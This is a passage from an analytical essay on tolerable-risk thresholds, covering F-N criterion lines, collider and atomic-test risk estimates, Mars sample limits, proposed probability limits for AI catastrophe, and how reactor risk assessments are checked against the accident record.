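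The transport committee multiplied the risk per tonne of dangerous goods at Canvey by the tonnage handled nationwide. It called the result a "national scrutiny level", at which officials should look harder for improvements, but could not decide whether that level, or any other, was intolerable for the nation. A guardian should probably avoid this method, because the permitted risk grows with the activity. If the number of laboratories working on dangerous viruses rose tenfold, so would the acceptable chance of a pandemic. HSE's abandoned limit for the whole programme is a better model because it stays the same however many plants there are.

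### The Dutch guide value

The Dutch guide value for accidents at hazardous plants that kill N or more people is $0.001/N^2$ a year. This permits accidents with 10 or more deaths at a frequency of up to 1 in 100,000 a year, 100 or more at up to 1 in 10 million, and 1,000 or more at up to 1 in a billion. Unlike the Dutch limit on individual risk, the guide value was never a hard legal limit. LPVL's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a note from a national platform of safety specialists, explains that municipalities had some freedom in how they dealt with it.

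The country has since moved away from the line. An evaluation found that F-N curves did not fit how local politicians and residents thought about danger. The Environment Act, which took effect on 1 January 2024, introduced "attention areas" around hazardous activities, where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. According to Eerste Kamer's *Aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (2023), these areas are meant to help local authorities make their own safety decisions early in planning an area.

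Authorities must still take account of group risk, which a municipal text in the Gemeenteblad (2026) defines as the yearly chance that at least 10 people die. The national system relies mainly on maps of where people need protection, but some authorities keep the old guide value as local policy. The province of South Holland, for example, wrote it into its policy rules under the new act (Provincie Zuid-Holland, *Overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels externe veiligheid*).

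### Unreasonable and inconsistent verdicts

Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that criterion lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions.

The unreasonable conclusions arise because a plant passes or fails at the single point where its curve is highest relative to the line. Suppose a plant can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people and happens once in 9,000 years. The British line allows once in 10,000 years, so the plant fails, though it kills only 0.011 people a year on average. The curve of a second plant follows the line exactly from 1 death to 1,000. This plant passes. Its average toll is the sum of the curve's heights:

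$$\sum_{n=1}^{1000} \frac{0.01}{n} \approx 0.075 \text{ deaths a year}$$

The plant that passes kills nearly seven times as many people as the one that fails.

Evans and Høj illustrate the inconsistency with a deliberately lenient line of $1/N$. One system has an accident every 10 years that kills 10 people, and another has an accident every 100 years that kills 100, so each is exactly on the line. For the two systems together, the allowance should double to $2/N$, and the pair should also be just tolerable. But accidents with 10 or more deaths happen 0.11 times a year against an allowance of 0.2, and accidents with 100 deaths happen 0.01 times a year against an allowance of 0.02. The pair therefore reaches at most 55 per cent of the permitted frequency.

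The definition of a "system" can even reverse the verdict. If both accidents were 50 per cent more frequent, each system would fail when assessed separately. Assessed together, the same accidents would reach only 83 per cent of the allowance and pass.

HSE partly deals with this by defining what counts as a single activity, such as everything one company controls on one site, or a whole railway line that carries dangerous goods. A guardian would need equally firm definitions. Otherwise it could turn a pass into a fail by counting a university's three laboratories as three hazards instead of one.

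Evans and Verlander would replace the line with statistical decision theory. The regulator gives each possible accident a disutility, a number for how bad it would be, multiplies it by the accident's probability, adds up the results and chooses the option with the lowest total. Because the totals add, grouping the plants differently doesn't change the result. This is a better way to compare two designs, but a rule that minimizes expected harm doesn't specify when the risk is low enough to stop reducing it. A guardian that followed it would behave like the minimizer that closes one laboratory after another, unless the sum also included the disutility of its interventions, which leads back to ALARP and its problems.

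### Are large accidents worse than their death tolls?

A slope steeper than −1 assumes that society minds 100 deaths in one accident more than 100 deaths in separate accidents. In 1992 HSE thought that people do react this way, and suggested that this was partly because a big accident often brings other losses and raises questions about who was responsible. If so, a regulator could count ruined land and political shock directly, instead of giving each death more weight. The psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1984 that the number of deaths is a poor guide to how people react. A train crash with many victims may cause little lasting alarm because people understand trains, while a small reactor accident can cause a great deal because people take it as a sign of worse to come.

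British practice has moved towards this view but has not fully adopted it. In its guidance for inspectors, HSE reported that research had questioned explicitly giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, and told inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths. But the procedure that Neilson and Nicholls outline for chemical sites still includes an "aversion disproportion factor" when a company compares a precaution's costs with its benefits.

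HSE defended F-N curves modestly, calling them a helpful tool "if used sensibly", in the absence of much else, and valuing them for comparing industrial accidents with natural disasters. The curves also show dangers that are easy to miss when looking only at individual risk. HSE gives the example of a supermarket near a chemical works, where a resident would face a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk. Each shopper's risk is tiny because they are there so briefly, but the building is always full, so a major accident would be a disaster.

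Evans and Verlander's objections seem decisive against using a line as the only test, but much less damaging to the curve itself. Anyone responsible for hospitals and evacuation would still want the curve, because it shows whether an average of 0.01 deaths a year means one worker killed every century or 1,000 neighbours killed once in 100,000 years.

### Extending the lines to everyone

The British criterion of 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year, with a slope of −1, gives a line of $0.01/N$. For 8.2 billion deaths, the British and Dutch formulas give

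$$\frac{0.01}{8.2 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-12} \qquad\qquad \frac{0.001}{(8.2 \times 10^{9})^2} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-23}$$

The first is about 1 in a trillion a year. The second is so small that, at that rate, the event would happen once in about five trillion times the present age of the universe. Two variations on the British line give other answers:

| Line | Permitted yearly frequency, 50 or more deaths | Permitted yearly frequency, 8.2 billion deaths |
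|---|---|---|
| 1991 committee (500 deaths at 1 in 5,000, slope −1) | 1 in 500 | 1 in 82 billion |
| HSE's 2001 criterion, slope −1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 820 billion |
| HSE's 2001 criterion, slope −1.2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 36 trillion |
| Dutch guide value, slope −2 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 67 billion trillion |

The British and Dutch limits differ by a factor of 500 at 50 deaths and by a factor of 82 billion at 8.2 billion deaths. Officials from the two countries could discuss the first difference with actual plants in mind, but nobody could use a plant or accident to choose between the limits at 8.2 billion deaths. Nearly all of the extra disagreement comes from the slope. If the line starts from HSE's 50-death point, each 0.1 added to the slope makes the limit for extinction 6.6 times stricter.

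The British and Dutch slopes are policy choices about factories, made for accidents that kill tens, hundreds or perhaps thousands of people, so more research can't narrow the gap as it could for a physical property like the strength of steel. Human extinction would kill over 5 million times as many people as the 1,500 casualties in the Canvey estimate. Choosing a slope for losses that large means deciding how much worse it is to lose everyone at once than to lose the same number in smaller accidents. The designers of a guardian need to answer that question, and extending the line can't help them, because the choice of slope already assumes an answer.

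Dutch officials ignored accidents far more likely than this. In the 2020 plans for attention areas, they left out any incident with a frequency below 1 in a billion a year, and they were discussing whether to raise the cut-off to 1 in 100 million. The guide value reaches 1 in a billion a year at 1,000 deaths, so for larger accidents it requires frequencies that the planners would have considered too low to map.

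HSE intended its criterion for large industrial sites and cautioned that the same figures might be wrong for quite different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The end of civilization is much further from an industrial accident than either of these, so the criterion provides little basis for deciding what risk of it is tolerable.

### The last 1 per cent

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the second and third was very much greater than the difference between the first and second, though he thought most people would say the opposite. Civilization is a few thousand years old and the Earth may remain habitable for at least another billion years, so the people alive at the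 time of the war could be a tiny fraction of all who might ever live.

An F-N line hardly reflects this difference. The two wars kill 8.118 billion and 8.2 billion people. The extended British line requires the second to be about 1 per cent rarer than the first, and the Dutch line about 2 per cent rarer. A steeper slope barely helps, because the number of deaths is the wrong quantity to base the limit on. If Parfit is right, the limit should drop sharply at the very end of the scale.

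Part of the reason holds even if we leave out future generations. The first war would leave about 82 million survivors, roughly the population of Germany, who could rebuild institutions and perhaps make another war less likely. The second would leave nobody to recover or to compensate the victims, and F-N lines and limits on individual risk both rest on the assumption that someone will be left to do so.

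The rest of Parfit's argument is more contested. Some philosophers hold that nobody is harmed by never being born, and for them the last 1 per cent is mainly another 82 million deaths. In practice, the survivors of the first war might never recover, which would make that war a catastrophe too, in the sense used for a guardian. The sharp drop would then come somewhere below 100 per cent, at an unknown point that depends on which people, places and skills survive.

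HSE's remark that some consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood" implies a sharper boundary, a vertical line on the graph with no permitted frequency for accidents to the right of it. HSE has rarely gone so far in practice. Its examples of outright bans are a chemical that causes cancer and is very hard to contain, certain lead glazes in potteries, and the employment of young people in some kinds of lead work. These were everyday dangers, and banning them was possible because manufacturers could use other materials or employ adults.

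A guardian could ban some activities on the same basis, such as making a virus designed to kill as many people as possible, which the world can easily do without. It would be much harder to apply the rule to everything that might conceivably lead to extinction. Ordinary vaccine research, for example, might give somebody the knowledge to make such a virus, but banning that research would leave people less protected against the next natural pandemic.

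## Probability limits proposed for hazards that threaten everyone

The British and American criteria deal with accidents that most of society would survive. A few scientists and officials have named, or declined to name, an acceptable probability for a disaster that could affect everyone. The figures range from 2 per cent to far less than 1 in 10 billion trillion.

### Compton and the burning atmosphere

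In 1942 about eight physicists were working in Berkeley on the theory of an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, so a hot enough explosion might start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the concern. In Compton's later account, which Nautilus retells, the physicists also feared that the hydrogen in the oceans might react. Hans Bethe did the calculation for nitrogen and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", according to the interview transcript published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015).

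Compton's number appeared only in 1959, in an interview with the novelist Pearl Buck. The physicist Adrian Kent writes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that Compton would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, but calculation put it slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Buck also quoted Compton as saying it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. If that quotation and Kent's figure are both right, Compton's principle sounded absolute, but he would have accepted a risk of up to a few in a million.

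It is hard to see how any calculation could have produced the figure. Teller and two colleagues argued in a report dated 1946 that the reaction could not sustain itself, but they gave no probability. They wrote that the complexity of their argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable". In the 1970s Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, but in 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent inferred that Compton probably did give the figure, since he could easily have corrected the interview and apparently never did.

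Bethe's own wording also became firmer. According to Time, he told a Senate committee soon after the war that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". By the 1970s he was writing that there was "no chance whatever".

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton may have thought this risk acceptable to get the bomb before Germany did, though Germany had surrendered by the time of the test. The three-in-a-million figure covers only one explosion. A country that tested 100 bombs at that level of risk would have about a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone.

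### What counted as reassuring at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. After press reports that it might destroy the Earth, the laboratory's director asked four physicists to examine the possible disasters, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Jaffe, Busza and their colleagues wrote the resulting report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*.

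The panel spent most of its effort on strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain many "strange" quarks. A negatively charged strangelet could attract ordinary nuclei, convert them and keep growing until it had consumed the planet. This could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough, those lumps were negatively charged, and the collider made them. The panel thought each of these conditions unlikely.

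Cosmic rays have been causing collisions similar to the collider's on the Moon for billions of years. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about $10^{28}$ collisions between iron nuclei have taken place on its surface without turning it into strange matter. To calculate a probability for the collider from this estimate, the panel had to assume how strangelets form, move and decay. Under different assumptions, the first version of the review put the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life below 1 in 5 billion, 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 10,000. It said that the two weaker bounds still left "a comfortable margin of error".

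Kent objected that no sane person would try to reassure the public with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. A second group, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, had used the observed rate of exploding stars to get a tighter bound of 1 in 50 million over ten years. They concluded that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and if each run carried a risk of 1 in 50 million, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be

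$$1 - e^{-1} \approx 63 \text{ per cent}$$

Neither group claimed that the risk was as high as its bound. A driver who has made 100 trips without a crash has learned that the chance of a crash is probably not much above 1 in 100 per trip, but it could be far lower. The risk from strangelets could be zero, and Kent accepted that it is zero if current physics is right. He objected to people treating the bound as sufficient reassurance by itself, without asking whether they would still go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound allowed.

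For the tighter bound, with the 6 billion people then alive, the expected number of deaths is

$$2 \times 10^{-8} \times 6 \times 10^{9} = 120$$

If a collider had a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would be about 120. Kent thought that no government would have authorised a collider that was certain to kill 120 members of the public. If people are at all averse to risk, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the same expected number of certain deaths. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, but he still needed another reason to think 1 in 50 million was low enough, and calling the bound "safe and stringent" did not give one.

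After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues tightened their bounds tenfold and removed the reassuring comments. They said they would not try to decide on an acceptable upper limit, and relied instead on "compelling physics arguments". This is a reasonable position for physicists. If a disaster would require several well-established theories to be wrong at once, they can argue against it without a numerical limit, though their readers must be able to judge the physics. Kent was less happy with the laboratory, because he understood that the US government had approved the collider partly because of the first version. Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to that version in April 2003.

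In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano examined whether the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva might produce stable black holes that would slowly swallow the Earth. They argued that, if so, cosmic rays would also have made black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, destroying stars that astronomers can still see. They concluded that there was no significant risk, but did not say what probability would have been significant.

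### One in a million billion

Kent did propose a number. He began with British policy on the disposal of solid radioactive waste, which called for operators to go on reducing the risk until it was below 1 in a million a year. The accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent used five. If a 1 in a million chance of killing five people is the most that policy tolerates without further effort, then for 6 billion people the equivalent is

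$$\frac{5 \times 10^{-6}}{6 \times 10^{9}} \approx 10^{-15} \text{ a year}$$

or 1 in a million billion. Kent said that an acceptable risk should be far below even this, because the calculation gives no extra weight to losing everyone at once and ignores future people. He then assumed that humanity could otherwise last another billion years at about its present size, which makes $10^{17}$ lives. Including them makes the limit ten million times stricter, at $10^{-22}$ a year.

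This is the same method as extending an F-N line with a slope of −1, and it has the same weakness. Another problem is that the waste policy limited individual risk in the most exposed group, and such limits do not depend on how many people share the risk. Read that way, the policy would allow a 1 in a million yearly chance of extinction, a billion times Kent's figure. Kent was probably right that nobody who wrote the policy meant to allow that, but the policy alone isn't enough to determine which reading to use.

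Kent discussed several objections. One was that he counted the experiment's possible harms but not its benefits. He partly agreed, since new physics might one day save many lives, but replied that benefits can make a risk worth taking without making it negligible. Another was that such strict limits would stop many kinds of human activity. Kent thought this objection premature until somebody identified the activities. He added that for the collider, more theoretical work and a cautious start could have lowered the bounds on the risk considerably.

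Some people at Brookhaven and CERN, the laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider, preferred what they called the "asteroid test". An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well end humanity, so the natural risk of extinction from asteroids is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. Under this test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than about 1 in a billion a year. The reasoning resembles the NRC's, except that the NRC allows only a thousandth of the background risk. Kent compared the asteroid test to the argument of an industry that kills 10,000 people a year and defends itself by saying that far more die naturally. The comparison seems fair, because a person who would have died anyway at 80 still has a complaint against whoever killed them at 40.

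### Martian dust

Space agencies face a similar problem because a rock brought back from Mars might carry living organisms. Nobody knows whether Martian life exists or what it would do on Earth, so agencies can't estimate the chance of a disaster. They have to limit the chance of a leak instead.

The European Space Agency paid the European Science Foundation, an association of research bodies, to convene a group of experts on the risk of samples from Mars contaminating Earth. According to their report, *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (European Science Foundation, 2012), the group started from a late-1990s guideline about particles at least 0.2 microns across. The report is the stated source for the numbers in the European standard of 2019. Under that standard, as quoted by the European Science Foundation (2026), the probability of releasing a single unsterilized Martian particle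 of 0.01 microns or more must be at most 1 in a million over the first 100 years after launch from Mars.

The particle in the standard is one-twentieth the diameter of the one in the old guideline. The requirement has become stricter because biologists now take smaller organisms seriously, while the level of risk people will tolerate has stayed the same. That is a better reason to revise a limit than the one behind Britain's falling radiation targets. Science 2.0's *NASA please take more care with Mars samples* quotes the 2012 group as recommending regular re-evaluation of both the particle size and the level of assurance.

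A one-in-a-million chance over a century averages 1 in 100 million a year, although most of the danger presumably comes when the capsule lands. The chance of a catastrophe is lower still, by an unknown factor, because most particles would contain nothing alive and most organisms from Mars would probably do badly on Earth. Like core damage frequency, the figure applies to a precursor to catastrophe that engineers can analyse.

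NASA's Mars Sample Return programme chose a qualitative safety standard. Its designers planned to sterilize stray dust, contain everything else in several layers and make the mission "As Safe As Reasonably Practicable". This standard is very close to ALARP, but it has no upper or lower risk cut-off.

### Figures for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed the best-known limit for AI. In a comment for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), he asked companies to prove they could reduce the yearly risk of losing control to 1 in 100 million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reasoned that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million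 and 1 in a billion.

Russell's starting point is stricter than what most regulators ask for. The NRC's benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and even the Dutch legal limit is 1 in a million. Russell may have had in mind the much lower figures that designers calculate for the newest reactors. The same adjustment applied to the NRC's benchmark would have given a limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. However, the adjustment looks far too small. The meltdown at Three Mile Island killed nobody directly, so it is odd to require that human extinction be only 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown. Russell's figure looks fairly moderate because the strict starting point lowers it and the small adjustment keeps it high, but reactor policy doesn't really support it.

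The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would let AI development continue if the chance of extinction were no higher than 2 per cent, a limit he called his "Faust parameter". At that limit, the expected number of deaths in the present population is 164 million. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, reports Aaronson's argument that other dangers threaten humanity anyway and that advanced AI might save us from them. This kind of argument is legitimate, since a risk can be worth taking to avoid a larger one, but it would justify 2 per cent only if AI removed at least that much risk from other sources or brought some other enormous benefit.

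Häggström, a mathematician, declined to name a figure. He thought a probability of $10^{-30}$ not worth worrying about, since crossing a street probably carries a higher chance of setting off a global disaster. A probability of one in a million already means 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he did not want to rely solely on multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss, which decision theorists still dispute. He said only that his limit lies far above $10^{-30}$ and far below the present risk, which he judged to be in double-digit percentages. He also warned against applying Aaronson's figure of 2 per cent to each new model separately, because after 35 releases at that risk humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

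In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and three of his students asked companies for an estimate instead of proposing a limit. They called it the "Compton constant" and defined it as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, as *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reported. Tegmark wanted several companies to agree on the calculation so that the result would create political pressure, and his own estimate was 90 per cent, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. The name is a little unfortunate, because Compton's figure most likely did not come from the kind of rigorous calculation that Tegmark wants companies to do before taking a risk on everyone's behalf.

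### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

AI companies rarely state an acceptable probability of disaster. Most set capability thresholds, which are abilities a model must not have unless the company has added certain protections. For example, a company might require much stronger safeguards before releasing a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares these with risk thresholds, which limit how likely a given harm may be.

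Koessler and colleagues considered risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds. A capability matters only because of the harm it might lead to, and that harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. A company that looks only at capabilities may unknowingly set one threshold at a much higher level of risk than another. But companies can test what a model can do far more reliably than they can estimate the resulting risk. The researchers therefore recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. For now, risk thresholds should inform these decisions without determining them. If a risk estimate came out too high, for example, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or bring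 in outside evaluators.

Here is how the conversion might work, with invented numbers. A company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that its model makes the difference in a successful biological attack. It expects one serious attempt every 20 years by people who would use the model. The model may then raise the chance that an attempt succeeds by at most

$$\frac{1/10{,}000}{1/20} = \frac{1}{500}$$

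Evaluators would look for the level of biological skill at which a model adds the permitted increase in risk, and the company would set its capability threshold there. If safeguards stopped nine out of ten attempts to get help, the permitted increase would be 1 in 50. Every input is debatable, but outsiders can identify the one they disagree with.

A threshold's meaning also depends on how many hazards it covers. American rocket launches used to have separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, each 30 in a million. The regulator later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, about the same total. A guardian AI would instead have to divide its threshold among the hazards.

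Koessler and colleagues also saw a problem with limiting only the risk that a model adds to the existing level. If each company includes its competitors' expected models in the baseline, every company can behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will. The researchers did not propose a specific limit. Other industries mostly copy one another's limits or look at the risks people already accept, but Koessler and colleagues thought AI might need a proper comparison of harms and benefits, because no other industry offers comparable benefits.

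In aviation, nuclear power, food and medicines, government agencies usually define the acceptable risk and companies have to show that they meet it. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, found that AI companies mostly govern themselves instead. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks companies to model severe risks and to define and justify their own criteria for accepting them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches a stricter system in which regulators compare companies' estimates with limits fixed in advance, but leaves policymakers to choose those limits. Russell also wants governments to set an acceptable level for each type of consequence, as he told NDTV in *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*.

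In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would apply to the whole industry and are defined by capability, so comparing them with a guardian AI's catastrophe threshold would require estimating the risk at each level of ability.

### Whether reactors and aircraft are a fair comparison

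At the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, experts from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed thresholds with AI companies and officials. Under American aviation rules, failures that prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports, under the heading "Beware the analogy", that participants doubted anybody could set a similar figure for AI, because the systems keep changing, there are few past incidents to learn from, and people use the same model for a vast number of purposes.

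Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. They are partly right, since Farmer proposed his limit on iodine releases eight years before the Reactor Safety Study. But reactor engineers could test pumps and valves one at a time, and a language model has no such parts with known failure rates.

Even a rough limit can constrain a decision. Koessler and colleagues pointed out that if a company has to set its limit beforehand, it can't wait to see the risk estimate and then declare that level acceptable. The company may instead be tempted to skew the estimate. Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, collected failure limits for bridges, aircraft and reactors and argued that the limit for extinction should be stricter than any of them. He also feared that regulators who demanded tiny probabilities of disaster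 from AI companies would get "fake low probabilities".

A rough limit is most useful when the estimated risk is far from it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10 per cent. Ten per cent over a decade is about 1 in 95 a year, which is about a million times Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million. If Russell's limit were 1,000 times too strict and Hubinger's estimate 100 times too high, the risk would still be about ten times the corrected limit. Anyone who accepts figures even remotely like these can conclude that the risk is above the threshold without knowing exactly where the threshold is.

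### How the figures compare

| Hazard | Figure | Period | Proposer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | 3 in a million, or 1 in 3 million | One bomb test | Compton, according to Buck | Asserted |
| Strangelets at RHIC | 1 in 10,000 | Ten-year run | First version of the Brookhaven review, later revised | Bound derived from the Moon's survival; its adequacy asserted |
| Strangelets at RHIC | 1 in 50 million | Ten-year run | Dar, De Rújula and Heinz | Bound derived from exploding stars; its adequacy asserted |
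| Any artificial extinction risk | 1 in a billion | Year | People involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN | Comparison with asteroids |
| Collider catastrophe | Far below 1 in $10^{15}$ | Year | Kent | Derived from policy on radioactive waste |
| The same, counting future people | Far below 1 in $10^{22}$ | Year | Kent | The same, with an assumed $10^{17}$ future lives |
| Release of a Martian particle | 1 in a million | First 100 years | European Science Foundation group | Expert advice that began from an older guideline |
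| Extinction through AI | 2 per cent | All further AI development | Aaronson | Asserted, with reasons |
| Extinction through AI | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | Year | Russell | Comparison with reactors; the size of the adjustment asserted |

The figures cover different periods, which makes them look closer together or further apart than they are. Spread over 20 years, Aaronson's 2 per cent is about 1 in 1,000 a year, 100,000 times Russell's more lenient figure. The events also differ, since a Martian particle that escaped would probably harm nobody.

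Only Kent derived a limit from an existing policy by steps that anyone can repeat, but a guardian couldn't use his limit as its threshold for all catastrophes together. Large asteroids alone would keep the total risk far above it, as would supervolcanoes by Ord's estimate. Kent meant the limit for a particular experiment that people could postpone or do without. A guardian's designers could likewise hold a new, avoidable hazard to a much stricter limit than the one for total risk, especially where the benefit is small. They would still have to set the limit for total risk separately, which none of the proposers in the table was trying to do.

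## Showing that a very small probability has been achieved

A guardian AI must be able to tell whether the risk is below whatever threshold its designers choose. Nobody can directly observe a probability of 1 in a million a year. Reactor engineers calculate such figures from the failure rates of parts, and the world's reactors have now run long enough to provide a rough check on the calculations.

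### An event tree and its weak point

Probabilistic risk assessment starts from an initiating event, something that disturbs the plant, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. Suppose that a reactor loses its outside electricity supply once in ten years and then needs a diesel generator to run its cooling pumps. It has two generators, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. If both fail, the crew has a few hours to restore power and fails to do so 1 time in 10. This invented event tree has four branches:

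| First generator | Second generator | Crew restores power in time | Result | Yearly frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | 0.099 |
| Fails | Starts | Not needed | Safe | 0.00099 |
| Fails | Fails | Yes | Safe | 0.000009 |
| Fails | Fails | No | Core damage | 0.000001 |

The last figure is the product of the four numbers:

$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

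In a real assessment, analysts draw many such trees and add up the frequencies of all the branches that end in core damage. They estimate the generator's 1 in 100 chance of failure with a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to its possible causes, such as a flat battery or a blocked fuel line. Operators test generators often enough to count the failures, so the calculation can reach a frequency far below anything anyone has observed.

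Multiplying the two generators' failure rates is valid only if they fail independently. Suppose that 1 in 20 of a generator's failures has a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel or a flood. The chance that both fail is then

$$\frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{100} + \left(\frac{19}{20} \times \frac{1}{100}\right)^2 \approx 0.0006$$

which is six times the original 0.0001. The core damage frequency rises to about 1 in 170,000 a year. On paper, a third generator would have cut the original figure to 1 in 100 million. With the shared cause, it only improves matters to about 1 in 200,000, because the flood disables all three.

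In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to cable insulation. The fire disabled one reactor's emergency cooling systems, but the crew cooled the reactor by other means. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami flooded nearly all the emergency generators. Touzet and colleagues, who adapt event trees and fault trees to AI, found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies like these, where a single event disables several safeguards.

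### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, examined two American reactors and estimated that each had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per year. According to the executive summary, the chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people was 1 in a million a year, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would kill that many. The study estimated that its probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction.

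The NRC then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In its 1978 report, the group favored the method and wanted regulators to use it more widely. However, it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and it judged the stated error bounds "greatly understated". Its reasons included thin data, poor statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. It also found that the executive summary described the study poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

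The accident at Three Mile Island came two months later and was the sort that Rasmussen's team had drawn attention to. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, whereas the study had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water. The study was therefore good at finding a plant's weak points, which requires only a rough idea of how large the risks are relative to each other. A guardian AI that compares $\hat{p}$ with $t$ needs the absolute probability, which the Lewis group did not trust.

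### Prediction and the accident record

The NRC's benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. If the world's roughly 440 reactors all exactly met it, they would average 0.044 core-damage accidents a year, or about one every 23 years. Whether the real record is worse depends on what one counts.

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) counts three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The number of events depends partly on whether the three damaged cores at Fukushima are counted as one event or three. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* includes any event that damaged a core and counts ten by the end of 2021, treating Fukushima as one.

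| What counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Accidents expected at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1.5 |
| The same, with three accidents at Fukushima | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1.5 |
| Any damage to a reactor core | 10 | 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 1.9 |
| Meltdowns after Chernobyl, to the end of 2021 | 1 | About 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.5 |

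Three accidents are only weak evidence against the benchmark. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, three or more would happen by chance about 19 per cent of the time. Counting Fukushima as three accidents makes the record look worse, but the three meltdowns are not independent evidence, because one tsunami caused them all. Ten or more accidents would happen by chance only about 1 time in 30,000, which would refute the benchmark if all ten belonged in the count. But broad counts often include small and experimental reactors from the early decades, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit, which partly melted in 1966 after a loose piece of metal blocked its coolant. It is reasonable to object that these were very different machines. The last row is biased the other way, because its period starts just after an accident.

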